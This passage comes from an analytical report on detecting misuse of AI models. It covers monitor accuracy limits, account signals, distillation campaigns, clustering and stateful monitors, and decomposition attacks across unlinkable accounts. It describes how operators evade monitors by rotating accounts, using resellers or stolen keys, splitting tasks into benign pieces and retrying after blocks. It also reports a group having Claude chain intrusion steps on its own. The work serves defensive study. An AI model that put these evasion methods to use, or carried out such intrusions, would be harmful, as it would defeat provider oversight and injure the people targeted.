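Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of abusive and legitimate users differ. It is 0 if both groups produce the same records equally often and 1 if their records never overlap. Balanced accuracy equals ½ plus half the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. That difference cannot exceed TV, whichever records the monitor flags, because TV is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of producing a record in any given set.

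Suppose that a fifth of the contractor's records contain something no shop would send, and the rest are indistinguishable from the shop's. Then TV is 0.2, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 60%. A monitor could reach it by catching that fifth and flagging nobody else. If the contractor removes the revealing details, TV falls to 0 and the limit to 50%, so a monitor that reads the whole record can do no better than chance, just like a single-exchange classifier when the likelihood ratio is 1.

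Xu tested this limit on a different problem, detecting when a system reveals one customer's data to another. When the records of leaks and normal answers followed the same distribution, nine language models all performed at about chance, as any detector would. But even in the easiest cases, such as a blood type given as someone's delivery address, the models averaged a balanced accuracy of only 61%, while a 20-line program caught every error. Telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 59% to 84%. If this holds for misuse too, a provider should tell its monitor what to look for, such as many supposedly independent personas that support the same politician, instead of asking only whether the conversation seems harmful.

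Jiao and Anderson found a similar failure with pairs of transcripts that had identical messages and final actions. The transcripts differed only in the description of the agent's tool, which made the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The verdicts of three ready-made safety classifiers were no better than chance. The information was present inside the models, though, since a simple measurement of their internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

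To use that information, they trained their probe on six sets of agent transcripts. The best version scored 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that reflects both missed cases and false flags, against 62.3 for the best existing classifier. When they tested the probe on each set after leaving it out of training, the score fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the same classifier. Nobody has published a training set of neutral-looking likes from real influence operations, so 65.7 is the better guide to what a provider could expect. Even that may be too high, because in the persona example the tool's description can be the same for both customers.

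The contractor's program may start a new run for each post, sending a persona and the post and getting back a decision such as "like, in 37 minutes". Each run then contains only one decision, so a monitor that reads the whole run has no more information than a single-exchange classifier. Hierarchical summarization could do better here, because it brings together many interactions from the same user. It might turn two thousand summaries, each recording a harmless like, into a report that one customer is acting for a hundred residents who all support the mayor. A public relations firm working with a hundred real supporters could prompt a similar report, so a reviewer would still have to find out whether the residents exist.

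## Signals from the behaviour of accounts

A provider also has information about its customers that never appears in a prompt, such as how they pay, where they connect from and how many accounts they have opened. It can see other patterns only by comparing many requests. The mayor's contractor could remove every incriminating detail from each request and still leave both kinds of evidence.

### What each signal can show

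The table lists the main account-level signals. An API key is the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider.

| Signal | What it can show | Legitimate accounts with the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and hours of use | A program, not a person, is sending the requests | Any business that runs jobs overnight |
| Fixed templates and batch sizes | One program wrote all the requests, even if they arrived through several accounts | Agencies that fill a monthly content calendar |
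| Many personas under one API key | One customer speaks for many characters | Game studios, and researchers who simulate social networks |
| Shared system prompts | Separate accounts use the same product or belong to the same operation | Clients of one software vendor, or people who copied a prompt from a public page |
| Network origin | Where the user seems to be, and which accounts share an address or proxy | Colleagues in one office, students on a campus, people who use VPNs for privacy |
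| Payment and sign-up data | Several accounts have one owner, or the owner is hiding | Staff who share a company card, or people who can only get a virtual one |
| Account rotation | Someone is avoiding usage limits or replacing banned accounts | Freelancers who keep a separate account for each client |

These signals are evidence of automation, common ownership or concealment, but they don't show that a persona is fake or that a ranked list will be used against the people on it. A hundred personas under one key could equally be fake citizens or villagers in a computer game.

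Refused requests are another useful signal, as with the Malaysian election platform. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for users who resubmit close variants of a refused request, and for sudden changes in what a user asks for. Honest users also rephrase refused requests, particularly if the refusal was a mistake, so the signal is stronger when the original request was plainly harmful.

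### The fake-news operation in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi propagandist's operation (GTG-54006) gives one example of a behavioural signature. One person ran it from Gaibandha District and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The program always asked for 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts in each batch.

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which corresponds to 100 batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. If the operator spread the work evenly across the 29 accounts, each produced only three or four batches. A volume limit low enough to catch such an account would be too strict for ordinary customers. The format is much more distinctive than the volume. Many people ask for 15 headlines, but very few ask for all three items in these quantities, and 29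 unrelated customers would be very unlikely to do so in Bengali.

Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations and banned the accounts. It expected the operator to return, so it built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures". It hasn't said which features these use, but it included the output format among the indicators it shared with other companies. Because the detections are based on an operation Anthropic had already found, they should help to catch the same program under a new account but would be little use for finding a different operation. The operator could also change features such as the batch size by editing a few numbers.

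The contractor's program would have a signature too, since every request contains a persona, a post and the same four allowed actions. But if the garden shop bought its program from the same vendor, its requests would have the same signature, so the provider would need to combine the format with other evidence.

### Combining weak signals

Bayes' rule, which the earlier discussion of classifiers applied to a single text, can also combine several signals. If the signals are independent, the provider multiplies the odds of abuse by the likelihood ratio of each one. In the example below, one account in 10,000 is abusive, and the likelihood ratios are invented.

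| Signal added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of abuse | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| A hundred personas under one key | 20 | 20 to 9,999 | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 15 | 300 to 9,999 | 2.9% |
| Requests all through the night | 10 | 3,000 to 9,999 | 23% |
| Payment card shared with a banned account | 20 | 60,000 to 9,999 | 86% |

Each signal is weak by itself. Even the shared payment card alone would leave the probability of abuse at 0.2%. Together, the first three signals justify having a person look at the account, and all four make abuse likely. But a provider that automatically banned every account with an 86% probability of abuse would be wrong about one time in seven.

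Short of a ban, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Such a check is a reasonable response to a 23% chance of abuse because most legitimate customers can pass it. It would not settle the contractor's case, though, since a real company can pass the check and still run fake citizens.

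The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that the signals are independent. A customer who uses a fixed template is probably running a program, and programs often run at night, so also seeing requests at night adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose 70% of abusive accounts and 7% of legitimate ones send requests all night, which gives the ratio of 10 in the table. Among accounts with a fixed template, the figures might be 90% and 45%, a likelihood ratio of only 2. With that correction, the first three signals give a probability of about 6% instead of 23%, and all four give 55% instead of 86%. Personas, templates and payment details may be correlated too, which would change the result again.

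A provider can avoid some of this error by counting how many accounts show the whole combination. Suppose it investigates every account with the first three signals and finds 50 abusive ones and 500 that belong to agencies, game studios and university laboratories. The chance that another such account is abusive is then about 9%, whatever figure the individual ratios would give. Reliable labels are hard to get, because investigators have to establish that the 500 are legitimate. If they miss the more careful abusers, the estimate will be too low. No provider whose work appears here has published likelihood ratios for its account signals.

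### Legitimate customers who look the same

An advertising agency's account can easily look the same as the contractor's in everything except the payment card. The agency keeps a written persona for each client's brand, sends requests from one template and schedules the work overnight. A game studio may generate dialogue for hundreds of characters in fixed batches, using one system prompt to keep them all in role.

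Researchers are perhaps the hardest case, because some simulate influence operations to study them. Running experiments like those in *IO Factory* on a commercial model would involve many personas, identical prompts and a shared political aim. The provider would need to know that every account in the experiment was simulated.

The calculation should also include evidence of innocence. If a verified agency with a public client list is ten times less likely than other customers to be abusive, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, which would reduce the 86% in the first calculation to about 38%. An honest agency can supply this evidence once and avoid repeated investigations, but a dishonest public relations firm may be able to supply it too, so customers who provide it should still be monitored.

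Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, which would require the number of legitimate accounts that Anthropic examined or could have banned. Some wrongly banned users never appeal, and people who run fraudulent accounts in bulk have little reason to. The totals also include bans for every reason, such as signing up from an unsupported location, so they don't show how often Anthropic mistakes an agency for an influence operation.

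### The study of 832 banned accounts

A provider with more flags than investigators also has to decide which accounts to examine first. The largest public study relevant to this question is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 actions in total from a summary of each account and matched them to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do.

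Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The score adds these components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear to pose no risk. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not the probability that an attack will succeed.

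The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The team also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so they were not a random sample. But the type of work also shifted toward higher risk, with more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered and fewer for help with phishing.

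Several traditional indicators were weak. The risk score correlated only weakly with the number of techniques an actor used (0.27) and with technical skill (0.28). Risk was about the same whether people used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap was presumably small because the model could supply much of the expertise that less skilled actors lacked.

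The best single marker was lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others. Only 54 of the 832 actors used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, which gives such activities a high weight. The marker would be more convincing if these actors had also gone on to harm more victims, but the study does not test this.

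GTG-1002, the espionage group that had Claude run most of its intrusions, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk actors had comparable profiles and several low-risk actors used more than 30. The group scored so highly because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack, read the results and continue to the next, against government and infrastructure targets in several countries. ATT&CK had entries for stealing a password and for logging in to another machine, but none for a model that decides to do one after the other, so a list of techniques made the group look much more ordinary than it was.

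Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding, the software around a model that chains its steps together, to become a better indicator of risk than individual requests. They argue that more and more actors are asking for help with operating inside compromised networks, so such requests will no longer distinguish the most dangerous actors, but scaffolding will still determine how quickly an attacker can work and how many victims they can handle at once. Anthropic is developing signals to detect long sequences of steps without human input and models that choose their next target.

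This forecast is plausible, but the study supports it mainly with one striking case. Autonomy is also common in legitimate work. Programmers let coding agents run for hours, and security firms build software that chains the stages of an authorised test. Scaffolding may help a provider rank accounts already under suspicion, but it is much weaker evidence that an account is abusive. A likelihood ratio for scaffolding, or for any of the other signals, can't be calculated from the study, because all 832 accounts had already been banned and it had no comparison group of legitimate customers.

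### Detecting distillation

Providers have had to rely heavily on behavioural signals to detect illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a normal technique when a company uses its own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from doing it with Claude. Individual requests often look like ordinary business use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The distillation becomes apparent when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

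That report, from February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms.

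By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Its software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

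The table gives the average number of exchanges per account in four of the campaigns. The averages are approximate because some accounts were probably active for only part of the period.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
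| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The average account in the Xiaomi and Moonshot campaigns sent fewer distillation requests a day than the garden shop, a small business that sends 60 a day for its three brand accounts. The campaign accounts may have carried other traffic too, since many belonged to proxy services with other customers. A limit on each account's volume would have caught Alibaba's accounts long before Moonshot's. This is probably why Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually.

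These cases show that a provider can uncover very large operations even when individual prompts look harmless. Anthropic has not published the recall or false-positive rate of its detection, so it is unclear how many smaller campaigns the company misses or how many legitimate customers it investigates.

Distillation is also easier to detect than most abuse of decisions. A company that wants to train a model needs a huge number of answers, concentrated on the abilities it wants to copy. The mayor's contractor needs only 2,000 decisions a day, 1/1,500 of Alibaba's peak. Anthropic also had simpler grounds for banning the distillers, because it does not offer Claude in China and many of the accounts used false identities or stolen cards. The contractor may be based in a supported country and pay with its own card.

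### Grouping similar conversations

A provider needs to group conversations by meaning to see that hundreds of accounts are sending variations of one prompt. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model first summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the embeddings into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and description, and an analyst can browse the clusters on a map.

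Even in 2024, Clio cost only $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the test measured how well Clio sorted conversations by topic, not how well it found abuse.

Anthropic used Clio to find abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but when investigators examined the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual roleplay. Anthropic also found accounts that resold access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their conversations together.

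Clio normally discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such systems, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that would be removed. This rule would hide a small operation, so Anthropic does not apply it when searching for abuse. Anthropic also lets a small number of authorised staff link the results of these searches to individual accounts. These exceptions improve detection but somewhat reduce users' privacy.

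Tamkin and colleagues said that Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster, because a mostly abusive cluster could include innocent accounts. They also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers, and found false flags on conversations about security programming, job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. The job applications may have been flagged because CVs contain the kind of personal information that appears in attempts to track people. Any monitor that looks for targeting could make the same mistake.

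Clio works poorly for rare behaviour, since a single serious case does not form a cluster. It could also group the contractor with the garden shop, because both ask for reactions to social media posts. An analyst might separate them by clustering on a different feature, such as the politician each persona supports, but would first need a reason to choose that feature.

### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

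Clio looks for patterns across a whole population. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025 instead keeps a record of each user and reassesses that record with each new request. They designed it for decomposition attacks, in which someone asks a capable model about each part of a dangerous question and uses a weaker model without safeguards to assemble the answer.

One test used 50 difficult biology questions, and some on cybersecurity, that well-guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Single requests were hard to judge. A ready-made safety classifier distinguished parts of these questions from parts of less harmful ones with an AUC of only 0.60, little better than chance. Training the classifier on examples of the attack raised the AUC to 0.76, and to 0.89 for jailbreaks, which look more suspicious.

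A simple stateful monitor would read a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It fails if the user sends enough innocent requests afterwards that the harmful ones are no longer among those it reads. Brown and colleagues therefore had a classifier pick out and store the most suspicious requests, however old. This produced the gains described in the account of trajectory monitors. In tests on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests, adding innocent requests still increased false positives considerably, because a longer history gives the classifier more chances to store an innocent request that looks suspicious.

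The design also assumes that the provider can link all of a user's requests to one identity. Brown and colleagues point out that someone who rotates accounts has to keep obtaining new ones, with new payment or verification details, and may create unusual patterns in the process. In the Bangladeshi operation, the use of 29 accounts would have split the history into short pieces, but it also left investigators with 29 copies of the same strange batch.

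*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records which components of a harmful project each user has collected across sessions. Experts first list the components, which for phishing might be a login page, an email template and a way to host the page. A model then marks which components appear in the assistant's output in each session. Magnet adds any new ones to the user's inventory and flags the user when the inventory covers enough of a project. In a test with 336 scenarios, it caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. That monitor's flags were correct 96.2% of the time, so its weakness was missed attacks.

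Magnet ignores repetition, because a second login page adds nothing to the inventory. This prevents a user from hiding components among duplicates, but it makes the method poorly suited to detecting abuse of decisions, where repetition is often the main evidence. Two thousand likes for the same mayor would count as one component, and only if the experts had listed it. The inventory also never shrinks, so over several years it could combine a login page, an email template and hosting instructions that an honest web developer produced for three different clients.

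### Clustering requests as they arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its monitor gives every request a suspicion score, as in the 2025 design, and groups related requests from different accounts, as Clio does. It compares each new request with the centre of each existing cluster and either adds it to the closest or starts a new one, because regrouping all past conversations for each request would be too slow. The monitor has a language model read requests across accounts only when a request is quite suspicious or its cluster has accumulated several moderately suspicious ones. This adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

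The team hid simulated cyberattacks, each split among several agents, in ordinary traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while blocking something in 1.47% of benign conversations. The best monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. At ten to one, the share of attacks caught exceeded 80%, with false-positive rates of about 2 to 3%.

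The gain is useful, but it shrank as benign traffic grew, and real abuse may be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. A false-positive rate of 1.47% per conversation is also high for a system that refuses requests. If errors were independent, a customer who had 50 conversations in a month would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the team compared each request with several related clusters. The monitor also unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attack even after switching to a new user ID.

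The monitor would probably do less well against the mayor's contractor. All the contractor's requests for likes would fall into one cluster, which helps, but the same cluster would also contain requests from every shop and agency with a similar program. The monitor passes a cluster to the language model for examination only after some requests in it have received raised suspicion scores. If choosing a like for a cheerful persona always scores close to zero, the language model never examines the cluster, however many accounts the contractor uses.

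## When accounts cannot be linked to one user

A hundred personas under one API key are a useful signal, but the mayor's contractor could spread them across fifty keys, two to each. A provider that knows the fifty accounts serve one customer can still add up their requests. A provider that doesn't know this has to guess from the requests which accounts belong together, even if it uses a monitor that compares accounts, like the clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues built.

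A provider can also make the opposite mistake and treat many people who share an account as one user. Anthropic's September 2026 cases include both mistakes.

### How linkage breaks

A reseller buys access to a model and passes other people's requests through its own accounts. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them produced the application in about an hour. The rest of the account's history was not evidence of that customer's intentions, and banning the account would affect every customer.

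Some of the accounts in Alibaba's distillation campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling them. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras and asked whether one targeted person was behaving abnormally. The request reached Claude even though the sender was not Anthropic's customer and thought Moonshot's model, Kimi, was answering.

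When someone misuses a model through stolen API keys, the account's payment and registration details are genuine but identify the innocent customer who owns the keys. A French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and blended the requests into the owners' normal traffic. A sudden change in how an account behaves may be the only sign of this kind of abuse.

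Some operators divide their work among several providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for its invented personas, a second model to suggest replies for paid workers and to score faces for attractiveness, and a third to make profile pictures. No provider had all the traffic, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others. The platform that gave virologists disguised access to Claude later used a more permissive model for biology requests that Claude would normally refuse, so Anthropic lost the evidence that those refused requests would have provided.

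The same platform used a service with zero data retention, so its customers' prompts left no record to search. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because a classifier blocked one request. The developers had also used ordinary accounts, where they discussed their academic customers. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

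A model running on the user's own computer sends no data to a provider, like decision software that runs on its owner's premises. It can also combine answers from several providers or accounts without the providers knowing.

### Two worlds with the same requests

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that secretly combining answers from requests the provider cannot link limits what any monitor can do. They distinguish between a linkable group, a set of requests that the provider can associate with each other, and an access coalition, a set of requests whose answers reach the same party. One coalition can span several linkable groups, and a reseller's account can contain several coalitions.

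Suppose a harmful project needs three pieces, A, B and C, each of which also has legitimate uses, and three accounts each request a different one. A single person might control all three accounts and put the answers together, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who need the pieces for their jobs. The account details and the wording, order and timing of the requests are the same in both cases.

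A monitor that decides from these records must make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world and nobody is harmed in the second. Blocking a request could prevent the attack, but the records still wouldn't show whether there had been one to prevent.

More computation does not help, because the proof also covers anything the provider calculates from the requests. Classifier scores, summaries, clusters, the model's internal activations and its draft answers would all be the same in both worlds. The result resembles a likelihood ratio of 1 for a single text, but it applies to the provider's whole record of requests and accounts.

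Sun and colleagues studied answers that combine into a harmful program, but the same reasoning applies to the persona example. Fifty accounts that each have the model choose reactions for two cheerful personas could belong to fifty local businesses or to the mayor's contractor. If the wording, timing and account details would be the same in both cases, the provider needs other evidence of who receives the decisions.

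### Why the grouping of legitimate users matters

A provider that cannot identify the attacker can still stop attacks by blocking more requests. This also blocks legitimate users who ask for the same things, so the harm depends on how many of them there are.

Suppose eleven requests for piece A arrive, ten from legitimate users and one from the attacker, and nothing distinguishes them. Pieces B and C are at least as popular. The provider can block all eleven requests, which stops the attack but wrongs ten people. If it tosses a coin and blocks all eleven only on heads, it halves the attacker's chance of success and wrongs five people on average. Sun and colleagues proved that no policy can do better when the attacker has one attempt and follows a fixed plan:

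lowest possible rate of attack success = 1 − B/D

B is the expected number of legitimate requests blocked, and D is the number the provider would have to block to be certain of stopping the attack. D is 10 in the example and 1,998 out of 11,393 legitimate requests in the team's main data. A provider willing to block 1% of those requests, or about 114, could therefore reduce the attacker's success rate only to about 94%, even if it knew exactly which piece every request supplied.

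The trade-off improves if the provider can recognise legitimate users. Suppose the ten legitimate requests for piece A always come from the same two engineering firms. The provider can allow requests from those firms and block the first request from an unfamiliar account, with little disruption to either firm. But if each legitimate request also comes from a new account, the same rule blocks all of them too.

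In Sun and colleagues' data, when legitimate requests for each piece came from one stable group, the provider could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of legitimate requests. It had to block 17.5% when each legitimate user appeared as a new group. The team also tried many random groupings between these extremes and found a median attack success rate of 80% when wrongful blocks were limited to 1%.

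The mayor's contractor is probably close to the worst case for the provider. New shops and agencies start scheduling posts every day, so a new account that asks for likes is quite normal.

Even the best case assumes that a blocked attacker cannot try again. If the attacker can return under a new identity, the success rate rises from zero to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen, provided that wrongful blocks stay at 1%. The attacker learns something from each block about what the monitor will allow, while the provider learns much less because it doesn't find out whether it blocked an attacker.

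### A test of ten policies

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 small programming tasks with unauthorised purposes and ran them only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task when they saw it whole, and the attacker's own local model could not complete it alone. The tasks split into 365 pieces that were each acceptable on their own. They also collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces as a form of matched benign use.

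For each piece, the team rotated which request counted as the attacker's without changing anything the monitor could see, so a policy could not succeed by recognising the style of the attack requests. A policy met the team's limits if it blocked no more than 1% of the matched benign requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

The ten policies were a baseline with no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and a privileged policy that had exact information about which piece each request supplied. The table gives results for some of them when the attacker had one attempt. The last row is a theoretical reference, not one of the ten.

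| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of pieces, combined across all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies stopped attacks reliably while staying within the limits. The running summary did best among those that met both limits, but stopped only about one attack in forty. The clustering monitor, which the team adapted from the design by Brown and colleagues, blocked nothing at the threshold chosen on separate data. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the policies that met the limits let through at least 99% of attacks at the first attempt and all of them at the second.

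Five of eight scoring methods separated requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, so misinterpreting the requests was not why the monitors failed. But once the team removed a phrase that appeared only in the benign requests, the same methods could barely distinguish the attacker's requests from matched benign ones, if at all. The privileged policy had the same difficulty. When it kept a separate tally for each visible account, every attack succeeded because no account collected all the pieces.

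In an easier version of the test, two of the monitors did well on the first attempt. One let through about 9% of attacks and the other let through none. After a single retry, about 99% of attacks succeeded against both.

### Where the assumptions may be too harsh

The attacker in this model can always obtain another identity that the provider cannot connect to the last one, but real operators often leave connections between their accounts. The orthopoxvirus relay shared proxies with a banned account farm, and the propagandist in Bangladesh sent the same unusual batch from 29 accounts. Anthropic's cases can't show how many operators leave no such trace, but some serious operators in them were not careful enough to keep their accounts completely separate.

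The model also assumes that many legitimate users want every piece. When the team cut benign requests to about one per attack request, attackers succeeded against two of the monitors only 40% and 65% of the time on the first attempt, though this rose to 84% and 100% after five attempts. This gives providers some hope of preventing misuse of rare technical capabilities, but almost none of preventing misuse through common requests, such as choosing whether to like or ignore a post.

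The 1% limit applies to a narrow group of users, and some providers might accept a higher one. If one legitimate request in a hundred needed a restricted piece, the privileged policy would block only about 0.2% of all legitimate requests. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused a larger share of real conversations. The blocked share would be much higher if the restricted activity were scheduling or ranking, because far more customers need it.

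Finally, a ban can't prevent a harmful program once the attacker has all the pieces. The mayor's contractor, however, needs new decisions every day, so a provider that takes three weeks to connect the fifty accounts can still stop the campaign. Slow investigations are therefore more useful against this kind of abuse than one would expect from the test.

The tasks were synthetic, so the results do not measure how often attackers succeed in practice. But they show that a better monitor cannot make up for being unable to link accounts if the attacker is careful. Sun and colleagues recommend information or constraints from outside the requests, such as reliable identities, costs for new accounts and restricted access. Providers already use several of these.

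### Identity checks

Anthropic asks some users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also ask for a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal. OpenAI occasionally asks for government identification too and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, makes no exceptions. It has a separate check for organisations that use its API, but those that fail keep their existing access.

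In the persona example, an identity check on all fifty accounts might reveal that one person owned several of them. If fifty different people passed, the contractor would at least have had to recruit them or obtain their documents. The check would not reveal that the citizens are fake. It would also reveal nothing about a reseller's customers, because only the reseller shows a passport.

It is unclear how freely Anthropic can use identity verification data to link accounts. The company promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, but it also gives preventing abuse as a reason for the checks. Matching one passport to several accounts would be the most useful step here, but the promise may not allow it.

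Some users object to the checks on privacy grounds. TechRadar reported concerns that their data might be stored and used for other purposes, which Anthropic denies. The rules also exclude people without a current physical document, since Anthropic does not accept digital identification. Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), criticised OpenAI's API check for verifying the organisation and not each person who uses its account.

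Determined criminals can sometimes pass identity checks. One group in Anthropic's report (GTG-50020) built up a stock of verified accounts at currency exchanges and online marketplaces. The checks are therefore better at limiting the supply of new accounts than at proving who controls each one.

### Identifiers for end users

An operator with thousands of users can help a provider tell them apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing each user's name or email address and sending the result with every request as a stable identifier. Hashing always turns the same text into the same code, which does not directly reveal the text. For visitors who have not logged in, operators can send a session number instead. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, these identifiers allow OpenAI to block one abusive user instead of the operator's whole organisation.

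OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, similarly sends providers a hashed identity that incorporates the customer's identifier for each user. If the customer doesn't supply identifiers, all its users share one identity, and blocking one can affect the rest. This gives honest intermediaries a practical reason to supply them.

If the contractor used a commercial scheduling product, an identifier could reveal that one of the product's users controlled a hundred personas. But if the contractor wrote its own program, it would choose the identifiers, and the provider would have no independent reason to trust them. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, so a reseller that wants to hide its customers can omit them.

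A stable code for each user intrudes on privacy less than a passport check does, but it still lets the provider build up a history of one person's requests. Anyone with a list of email addresses may also be able to work out whose code it is, unless the operator adds a secret to each address before hashing it. Services that promise anonymity would have the most reason to object if providers made identifiers compulsory.

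### Costs for new accounts

A fee for each new account falls most heavily on people who need many. At $20 per account, the garden shop would pay $20, the contractor would pay $1,000 for fifty, and Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have cost about $108,000. The fee could make selling cheap fake likes unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a large AI company or an intelligence service. It would also do little to stop people who use stolen keys, because the keys' owners have already paid.

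A provider can make blocked accounts harder to replace without charging for new ones. An identity check takes time, and Anthropic places a technical restriction on new API accounts that use Fable 5.1, to prevent a common method of extracting Claude's reasoning. A provider could similarly give new accounts a low request limit and raise it as they build up a record. This would address the problem of retries in the analysis by Sun and colleagues, since a blocked attacker could not immediately return with a fully usable account.

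The provider would learn almost nothing directly about the contractor from these measures. The contractor might respond by putting more personas in each account, which would make the pattern easier to see. The measures would burden students, small charities and people in poorer countries more than established companies, and those groups have the best grounds for objecting. The platform for virologists was back within days of a ban, so the current obstacles to returning seem too weak to deter at least some operators.

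### Keeping data long enough to compare it

Zero data retention protects customers from leaks and from employees reading their data, but it removes the history that stateful monitors need. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring at least 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to the Fable and Mythos models on every cloud platform. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must keep them by law. Customers with zero data retention can still use it with older models.

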